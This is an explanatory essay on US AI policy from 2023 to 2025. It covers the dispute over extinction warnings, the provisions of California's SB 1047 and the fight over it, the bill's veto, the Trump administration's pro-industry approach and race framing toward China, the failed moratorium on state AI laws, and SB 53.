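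The only evidence on institutions is the record of 2023, and most of it contradicts the charge that extinction warnings drew attention away from present-day harms. Between June and November, members of both parties introduced bills on liability for AI content, workers' rights, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the forums and the executive order all gave more space to present-day harms than to extinction. Funding for work on those harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On November 1, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

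The critics' best evidence comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at the start of November, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Vice President Kamala Harris, who traveled to Britain for the summit, focused instead on harms to individuals in a speech in London, asking whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts him off from his health plan.

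None of this can show what Congress would have done without the extinction warnings. Congress passed neither the bills on present-day harms nor the licensing plan, so even if the warnings took up time that would have led to a law against algorithmic discrimination, they did not lead to another law in its place. Congress had also failed for years to regulate social media, a debate that involved no warnings of extinction.

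Some critics on the left thought the network had done a different kind of damage. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused EA think tanks of using their access to Biden's White House to present AI as a new arms race. If so, the newcomers gained influence partly by reinforcing a fear that already existed in Washington.

### Who gained from the fear

The charge of self-interest has some support. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Altman signed the extinction statement while suggesting that OpenAI might leave Europe over a proposed law covering copyright, privacy and police use of AI. Warning of a future threat costs a company nothing today, and nobody can disprove the warning. It also advertises the product by implying that the technology is powerful. A licensing system could also protect companies that already have lawyers and safety teams from competitors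 that do not.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* finds that a similar argument has a gap in its reasoning about hype. Investment in AI surged after 2022, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then frightened people. The paper also concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms.

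One can also check which executives spread the fear. If it served the big technology companies, their leaders should have been the loudest. Most of them said the opposite:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast."
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and in 2024 he still thought that nothing his field was about to build posed an existential risk.
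- Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and in December 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them.
- Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, whose company grew from $421 billion in value to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT, told the New Yorker in November 2023 that he had never worried about the technology at all.

There were exceptions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, as did Bill Gates, who no longer held a post at the company. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade. But Zuckerberg plainly did not think such warnings were good for business. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

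The executives who did talk about extinction ran specialized AI laboratories, and they began before they had much to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This contradicts the idea that the warnings were a Big Tech plan. Leaders who sincerely believed in the danger may still have favored remedies that suited them, but public statements cannot settle whether they did.

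Altman's later statements fit the suspicion, though they would also fit an honest change of mind. Looking back in 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* contrasted the man who came to Washington in support of broad regulation with an industry that now hired lobbyists to avoid it. His account of the danger changed much sooner. In November 2023, six months after the hearing, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. In September 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of intelligence that named a single downside, the effect on jobs, which was the danger Blumenthal had originally taken him to mean.

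## 2024: California's safety bill splits both places

When Altman published that essay, the governor of California was deciding whether to sign Senate Bill 1047, which OpenAI opposed. The bill would have made the companies that build the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Silicon Valley was divided over the bill, and the best-known members of Congress to take a side opposed it. Neither version of the coastal story predicts this. Silicon Valley's companies should have supported the bill if they were more worried about AI than Washington was, as Rinehart found, or opposed it while Washington supported it if they were less worried, as Harbath found.

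Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. He published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill the following February. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the extinction statement.

### What the bill required

Wiener was aiming at models that did not exist yet. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on a company that trained a model only if the training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order had used the same number of operations but no cost threshold. The cost threshold protected small firms, because computing gets cheaper every year and a limit on operations alone would eventually reach them. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations,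 but the cost threshold would rise only with inflation. A company that adapted someone else's model that met both thresholds took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

The precautions had to prevent "critical harms," of which there were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
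- losses on the same scale from an AI that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity

A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

The bill would have required the developer to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of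 critical harm. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

The shutdown requirement caused a lot of confusion. It covered training and any copies of the model that the developer controlled. A developer that had published a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

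If a company broke the rules and someone died or lost property, or public safety was in imminent danger, the state attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. A court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies building similar models, which gave each company a legal reason to be at least as careful as its competitors.

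Wiener had softened the bill to get it this far. Calvin explained the last big round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

| | Before August 15 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
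| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Adapting someone else's model | A limit on operations only | A $10 million price test as well |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Published, with sensitive parts removed |

Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI complained that the bill's amendments appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and people who build on open models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

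### Silicon Valley takes both sides

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the Valley's most prominent investors in AI, had made the accelerationist case in October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that AI could end many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths. He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder." Effective altruists also count lives, but they include the risk of extinction, which Andreessen leaves out. His argument works only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny or if no rule could reduce it, and he estimated neither. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, point out that he listed existential risk together with tech ethics and social responsibility under the heading "The Enemy." He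 treated the existential risk and tech ethics camps as one opponent, though they had spent 2023 accusing each other of distraction.

His firm made a more practical case to Wiener in a letter of August 2. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that the bill would burden start-ups, many of which had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that Chinese companies were catching up. But the bill counted only the money spent on a single training run, not the total a company had raised. The firm also named three existing models that had passed the 3 × 10^25 limit, although that limit applied to adapting a covered model, not to training one from scratch. Its objections about perjury and the missing price test for adapted models were stronger, and Wiener fixed both problems two weeks later. The firm also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to build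 a biological weapon. But that law punishes the attacker, and Wiener wanted developers to make an attack less likely.

Meta's objection had more to do with its business. It publishes its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and people had downloaded the third version 20 million times by August. Meta cannot control what people do with those copies, so it faced more risk from liability for critical harms than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about open source. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to ThePrint. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that lawmakers should address harmful applications and leave the technology alone. IBM had taken the same position before the Senate a year earlier.

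NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical," since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but that could not settle the matter, because the bill was meant to prevent the first case.

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote from San Francisco on August 21 and took opposite positions on the bill. Jason Kwon, who signed the letter from OpenAI (2024), argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California. He did not deny the dangers, and he said states could handle narrower problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing, yet the company opposed Wiener's bill, which required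 no license. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, Wiener replied that he was only asking the laboratories to run tests they had already promised. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but added that "Congress has not done so, and we are skeptical Congress will do so."

Dario Amodei shared that skepticism. In July his company had offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and he judged the August version to be about halfway between the original and what he had asked for. He told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He thought people might seriously misuse AI for biological or cyber attacks in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He particularly liked the requirement that companies be honest about their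 safety protocols, because nothing then stopped them from misreporting their test results. He was still uneasy that the attorney general could ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic already had such a protocol, so the bill would have placed little burden on it and forced some competitors to catch up. Its support is therefore weak evidence that its leaders were more afraid than others. But this kind of self-interest does not explain the split, because OpenAI and Google had similar protocols and opposed the bill. The clearest difference between the two letters is how long each company was willing to wait for the federal government to act.

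Other people in the field supported the bill with fewer reservations than Amodei. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation." Lawrence Lessig, one of the signatories, had once contrasted the codes of the two coasts. Elon Musk, who by then owned an AI company, called it a tough call but thought California should probably pass the bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including some from companies that were lobbying against it.

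### California's members of Congress object

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, though she said she rarely commented on state bills. The committee's Democrats published her letter (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, so companies would be liable under unfinished standards. She thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She also feared that companies would stop publishing open models, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

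In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) said he was worried about new pathogens and about attacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. He called these harms "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" and denied that existential risk was his subject. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on deepfakes, discrimination and similar issues, and explained that the legislature usually addresses such issues in separate bills, while Congress bundles them. He also told Lofgren that she had misread the shutdown rule.

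The bill's text supports him, since it does not list extinction among the critical harms. But Lofgren was not the first to link the bill to extinction. In June, the staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had presented the bill as a strong defense against people losing control of AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction," a phrase from an open letter by current and former AI company employees. The analysis also defined a shutdown more loosely than the final text did, although it said that open models would contain no permanent kill switch.

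On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, a request they admitted was "somewhat unusual," according to Government Technology. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker and San Francisco's representative in the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico suggested that she might have had a family reason, since Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, she denied that elections had anything to do with her opposition.

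The August amendments did not persuade the critics. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new reporting rules but argued that the bill would barely hinder anyone trying to build a biological weapon, because a developer in another state could publish the same model and Californians could download it. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such a weapon. They said they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but argued that the state should defer to Congress on this issue.

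All the signers of these letters were Californians, so the letters don't represent the view of Washington as a whole. Several signers had districts in or near Silicon Valley, whose economy they said they were protecting. But they used the argument of Washington's civil rights camp, that lawmakers should deal with the harms people already suffer, and in this case it helped the Valley's largest companies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven when Google's employees rebelled against it, praised the bill for addressing near-term risks to national security.

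### What Congress was doing instead

OpenAI and Lofgren both wanted federal rules. By the summer of 2024, there was little sign that Congress would write any.

In May, Schumer and his three partners had published the roadmap their nine forums were meant to produce. Their clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside the military. They proposed much less control over AI than people had called for in 2023, when Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a licensing agency and the signers of the extinction statement wanted the risk treated as a global priority, as serious as nuclear war. Schumer's group proposed neither an agency nor a license. It asked the committees of Congress to work out when, if ever, the government should require tests before a model's release. It also asked them to define AGI and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was.

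People who worried about present-day harms did not get much either. Arnold and Toner found few concrete recommendations in the document apart from the spending, and noted that dozens of AI bills had stalled. They blamed the feud between the "doomers" and the "ethicists" for leaving industry lobbyists with little opposition. They thought the two camps could have worked together on outside audits, public reporting of incidents and clear liability. Wiener's bill included all three in some form but did not unite the camps.

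Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 hirings of lobbyists for AI issues in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. The 2023 hirings involved 2,136 individuals, since several clients often hire the same person. The number of organizations lobbying on AI nearly tripled to 460 in 2023 and was 462 in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Lawmakers and lobbyists considered the lobbying campaign a success, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. But Congress seldom regulates technology, so its inaction is weak evidence that lobbyists persuaded it.

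Some lawmakers' opinions did shift. In May 2024, Bordelon, who had reported on the AI fellows in 2023, wrote in Politico that IBM, Meta and others were lobbying against licensing and gaining the upper hand. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI who co-led the House AI task force, reported growing doubt in Congress about the gravest warnings. The other co-leader, Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement but now wanted people who asked for a law to name the specific harm it would prevent.

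The extinction statement contained no answer to that, but Wiener could at least point to his list of critical harms. He would have had more trouble with the second half of the question, whether the law would prevent those harms, and Lofgren and Eshoo attacked him on that point.

### Would the bill have survived in court?

Rinehart thought the argument might not matter, since courts would probably strike the bill down. He named three grounds and was puzzled that so few of the bill's supporters seemed to care.

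One was free speech. Federal courts have recognized since the 1990s that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment. If a published model is speech too, a state that forbids its release has to meet a demanding standard. Lawyers disagree about whether a file of billions of numbers expresses anything.

Another was the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that limits when companies storing people's data may give customer records to the government. Wiener's bill would have made operators of large computing clusters collect the identity, payment details and internet addresses of customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. The operators would have had to keep their compliance records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request.

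The third objection was that the bill would burden interstate commerce too heavily. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden it out of proportion to the local benefit. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's burdens would be tremendous, that its benefits to California would be practically nil, and that it was not limited to companies with a connection to the state.

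Wiener answered that last complaint in his reply to Lofgren, arguing that the law would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, and that few would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid a safety test. The final text's definition of a developer does not mention doing business in California, so a court would have had to read that limit into it. But in the Supreme Court case that Andreessen Horowitz relied on, a 2023 dispute over pork, the Court let California keep a law that mostly affected farms outside the state. On stored communications, the bill had a clause saying it would not apply where federal law preempted it. That clause did not answer Rinehart's First Amendment objection, which was probably his most serious and which no judge ever had to decide.

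### The veto

The state senate gave the bill final approval on August 29 by 29 votes to 9, and Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29, mainly because it judged models by their size. He wrote that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model and would apply strict standards to the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

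Addressing the first complaint would broaden the law to more models, while addressing the second would narrow it to fewer uses. The second also fits poorly with the harms on Wiener's list, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. On whether to regulate models or their uses, the governor of Silicon Valley's home state had taken a position closer to that of IBM, a New York company, than to Altman's.

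Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought such matters belonged to the federal government. A California-only approach might well be warranted, he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, but it had to be based on evidence.

In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren still congratulated Newsom, repeated that the issue should be handled at the federal level, and said that Congress and the administration were both acting on it. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Congress did not pass a federal law on the issue in the following year, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

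## 2025: Technology investors shape federal policy

Lofgren was counting on an administration that had less than four months left. Donald Trump won the November election, and on December 5, 2024 he chose David Sacks, a San Francisco investor, for a new post as the White House's AI and crypto "czar." Several of the officials who set AI policy with Sacks over the next year also came from the technology industry, where they had worked for investors and military suppliers. They did not come from the community that had warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they thought the government had been afraid of the wrong things.

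### An investor in the White House

Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal and then ran a venture capital firm. *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) describes him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. He had hosted a campaign event at his San Francisco home in June 2024 and was close to JD Vance, the incoming vice president. According to Mintz's *Trump Taps David Sacks as AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), he would do the job part-time and keep working at his fund. He could serve up to 130 days a year without selling his investments or disclosing them publicly, but he had to stay out of decisions that could affect his holdings.

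Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the careers of his colleagues. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Vance had worked at a venture firm belonging to Peter Thiel, the early backer of both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Thiel also gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Transformer is not a neutral observer of this change, because its main funder is Open Philanthropy, whose own network had been influential under Biden, but these careers are a matter of public record.

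Trump had few settled views on AI. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Smith (2025) recalls that Trump barely mentioned it during the campaign. In a 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul, Trump worried that a deepfake might start a nuclear war, but concluded that AI was going to happen anyway and that the country had to stay ahead of China. The day after his inauguration, he stood beside Sam Altman to announce a $500 billion investment. An administration official told Smith that Trump became more interested when he saw that AI companies could spend far more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big carmaker might promise. This is one anonymous account, but it would help explain why Trump relied on people who had already made up their minds about the technology.

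### Regulation as the danger

In announcing the appointment, Trump said Sacks would steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship," according to Mediaite's *Trump Names Musk Associate as 'White House A.I. & Crypto Czar'*. That danger had hardly come up in the debates of 2023 and 2024. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their opinions, and they expected AI companies to do the same.

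Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a new one, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance." It also called for AI systems free from ideological bias. It did not replace the safety reports that Biden had required from developers, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

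Vance took the same message abroad on February 11, 2025, at an international summit in Paris, part of a series that had begun with Britain's AI Safety Summit. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that people usually met new technology with too much fear of risk, according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

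In a passage captioned on Dailymotion, Vance said that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, and he suggested asking whether such safety rules would help the public or the incumbent. California's 2024 bill does not fit this pattern well, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to it. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025) also records his criticism of censorship, authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance, and image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black. He rejected the idea that AI would replace workers. Near the end, he acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but he wanted governments to focus on the opportunity.

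In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the Washington launch was hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings lawmakers and technology investors together, and by *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks presents with three other investors. Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction. They described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and presented losing as the main danger. To win, they wrote, the country needed fewer rules, more power plants and exports of American AI to allies, among other things. In a statement quoted in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, Sacks said the country also had to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI."

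Many of the plan's less prominent recommendations would have pleased the people Sacks opposed. Officials wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that the government should test for these risks with the developers. They wanted to require laboratories that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this rule rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood," so developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They proposed a research program on the problem because the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict, and did not mention a risk to humanity.

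These recommendations won the plan some support. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised its provisions on infrastructure and safety testing but asked for strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about their work. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, said in ARI's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan combined more oversight of AI systems with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations." ARI objected in particular to the proposal that agencies consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money.

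### The race with China

The belief that China might win allowed officials to treat caution as a danger. If advanced AI brings decisive economic and military power, and China is close behind and wants that power, then any rule that slows American companies makes the worst outcome more likely. Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that America must win the AI war.

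People on both coasts had been making the argument for years. Transformer dates it to 2017, when the Chinese government alarmed American defense and technology circles by announcing that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Wang and Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and their companies won large military contracts.

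People worried about extinction also contributed to the argument. Some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls had come from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. After ChatGPT, they increasingly feared that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, giving whoever built it first a lasting lead. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei recommended that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals, a strategy he credited to a RAND draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

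Sacks and his colleagues still saw AI as a race with China, but they changed their definition of winning. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology instead of Chinese technology, and he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China learning to make its own. Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to keep chips from China regardless of the consequences. In December 2025 the administration cleared the chipmaker NVIDIA to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of each sale. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Trump's preemption executive order*, the H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the best chip NVIDIA could previously sell there. Analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation doubted that the sales would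 keep China dependent on American chips, because China's own chip industry would continue to grow.

That same month Tarun Chhabra told senators how to protect the American lead in AI in his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He ran national security policy at Anthropic and had previously worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. Anthropic and the White House both said they wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about selling it chips because they had different views of how soon AGI would come.

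One objection to the race argument is that China may not be trying to build AGI first. Transformer points out that the government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and aims to spread AI through the economy. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into a national project. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. This objection is serious for the version of the argument that Biden's officials held, but weaker against Sacks's, because a country trying to put its AI into every industry is competing for the prize he described. American chip controls may also be part of the reason for the low spending, which makes it ambiguous evidence of China's intentions.

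The value of being first is uncertain too. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, asked in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* whether a six-month lead would become permanent or only add a little to economic growth, given how quickly companies copy one another. Others worry that talking about a race helps create one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the race gives governments an excuse not to address the harm AI is already doing to people. In its view, both Biden and Trump used the power of the state to support the companies.

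### Two officials who expected AGI soon

In March 2025 the New York Times published "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," a conversation between its columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI. Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he had been trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously.

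He did not share Vance's view that safety and progress compete. He pointed out that safety rules had helped the early railroads. He worried that unchecked use of AI would erode people's rights, a concern he shared with Washington's civil rights camp, and he was uneasy about how loosely people guarded AI secrets at San Francisco house parties. He was much less definite when asked what the government should do about AGI. He thought one could see it coming without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

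Marcus put the chance of AGI within two or three years at almost zero and complained that neither man had considered that it might take longer. He cited a disappointing new release from OpenAI and models that could not reliably multiply 20-digit numbers, though much stronger models have since replaced those of early 2025. He also objected to Klein's sources, a criticism that does not depend on the models' abilities. Klein believed AGI was imminent mainly because people in industry and government had told him so, and Marcus suspected that the officials had got the idea from companies that needed to justify their valuations.

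The Times title was also an overstatement. Buchanan could describe what he and his colleagues had believed, but by March they had left the government, and Krishnan and Sacks had replaced them. When only a handful of appointees hold an estimate of when AGI will arrive, their successors may not share it.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thought concern about AGI had hardly reached Washington. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech that year to technologists visiting the capital, he said that many people worried about AGI, including some in the room, had once avoided discussing it with the government because they feared speeding up the race. As a result, he said, many in Washington did not know or did not believe that AGI might come soon. He said the country had perhaps a thousand days left, and called the divides between Washington and Silicon Valley more threatening to the republic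 "than any foreign adversary."

According to Beall, the United States was racing China for economic and military power while humanity raced to learn how to control a superintelligence before someone built one. He wanted to win the first race without causing a disaster in the second. For the first, he recommended tighter chip controls, faster military adoption of AI, and as many as 20 more export deals like a recent one with the United Arab Emirates. For the second, he wanted alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, secret government tests for loss of control, and a treaty with China on AGI. He also asked his audience to consider nationalization, which he admitted libertarians like himself would loathe.

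The two parts of this program conflict, because the data centers and energy that Beall wanted for the contest with China would also bring a superintelligence closer. He did not explain how to build them without doing so. His explanation of the gap is more persuasive. He said that members of Congress, officials of both administrations and people in industry had told him that nothing could stop the race. If so, some people on both coasts already knew about the danger, and explaining it to them again would not be enough.

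### Congress and the states

While Beall was asking Washington to prepare for AGI, Congress was deciding whether to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed Trump's budget bill, which contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI. Senate rules keep purely regulatory measures out of a budget bill, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funding. IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) describes a version in which states that wanted federal funds for AI infrastructure would have to leave AI unregulated for ten years.

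The White House supported the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general from both parties, and Anthropic, which called it "too blunt." Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also campaigned against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Engadget, *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*).

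Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The objections that defeated it were mostly about children, performers and states' rights, and few senators needed to believe that AI could cause human extinction to vote against it. Three weeks later, the Action Plan proposed withholding AI funding from states with laws it considered burdensome. Opponents quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) called this the same moratorium under a different name.

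California then passed the kind of law the moratorium would have blocked. After vetoing Wiener's first bill, Governor Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety work. Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The law keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations used in training a model. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

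Wiener had dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. But SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe, so the law now included a fear he had disclaimed in his letter to Lofgren. A Democratic legislature passed the bill, and Anthropic, unlike most of the industry, publicly endorsed it, which annoyed the White House.

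### "Appropriate fear"

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark published a talk he had recently given. Clark, a former technology journalist, is a co-founder of Anthropic and was then its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared himself to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair. He argued that people who look closely at today's AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature," and that those who insist it is only a tool are fooling themselves. He was afraid because he was optimistic about how far the technology would go.

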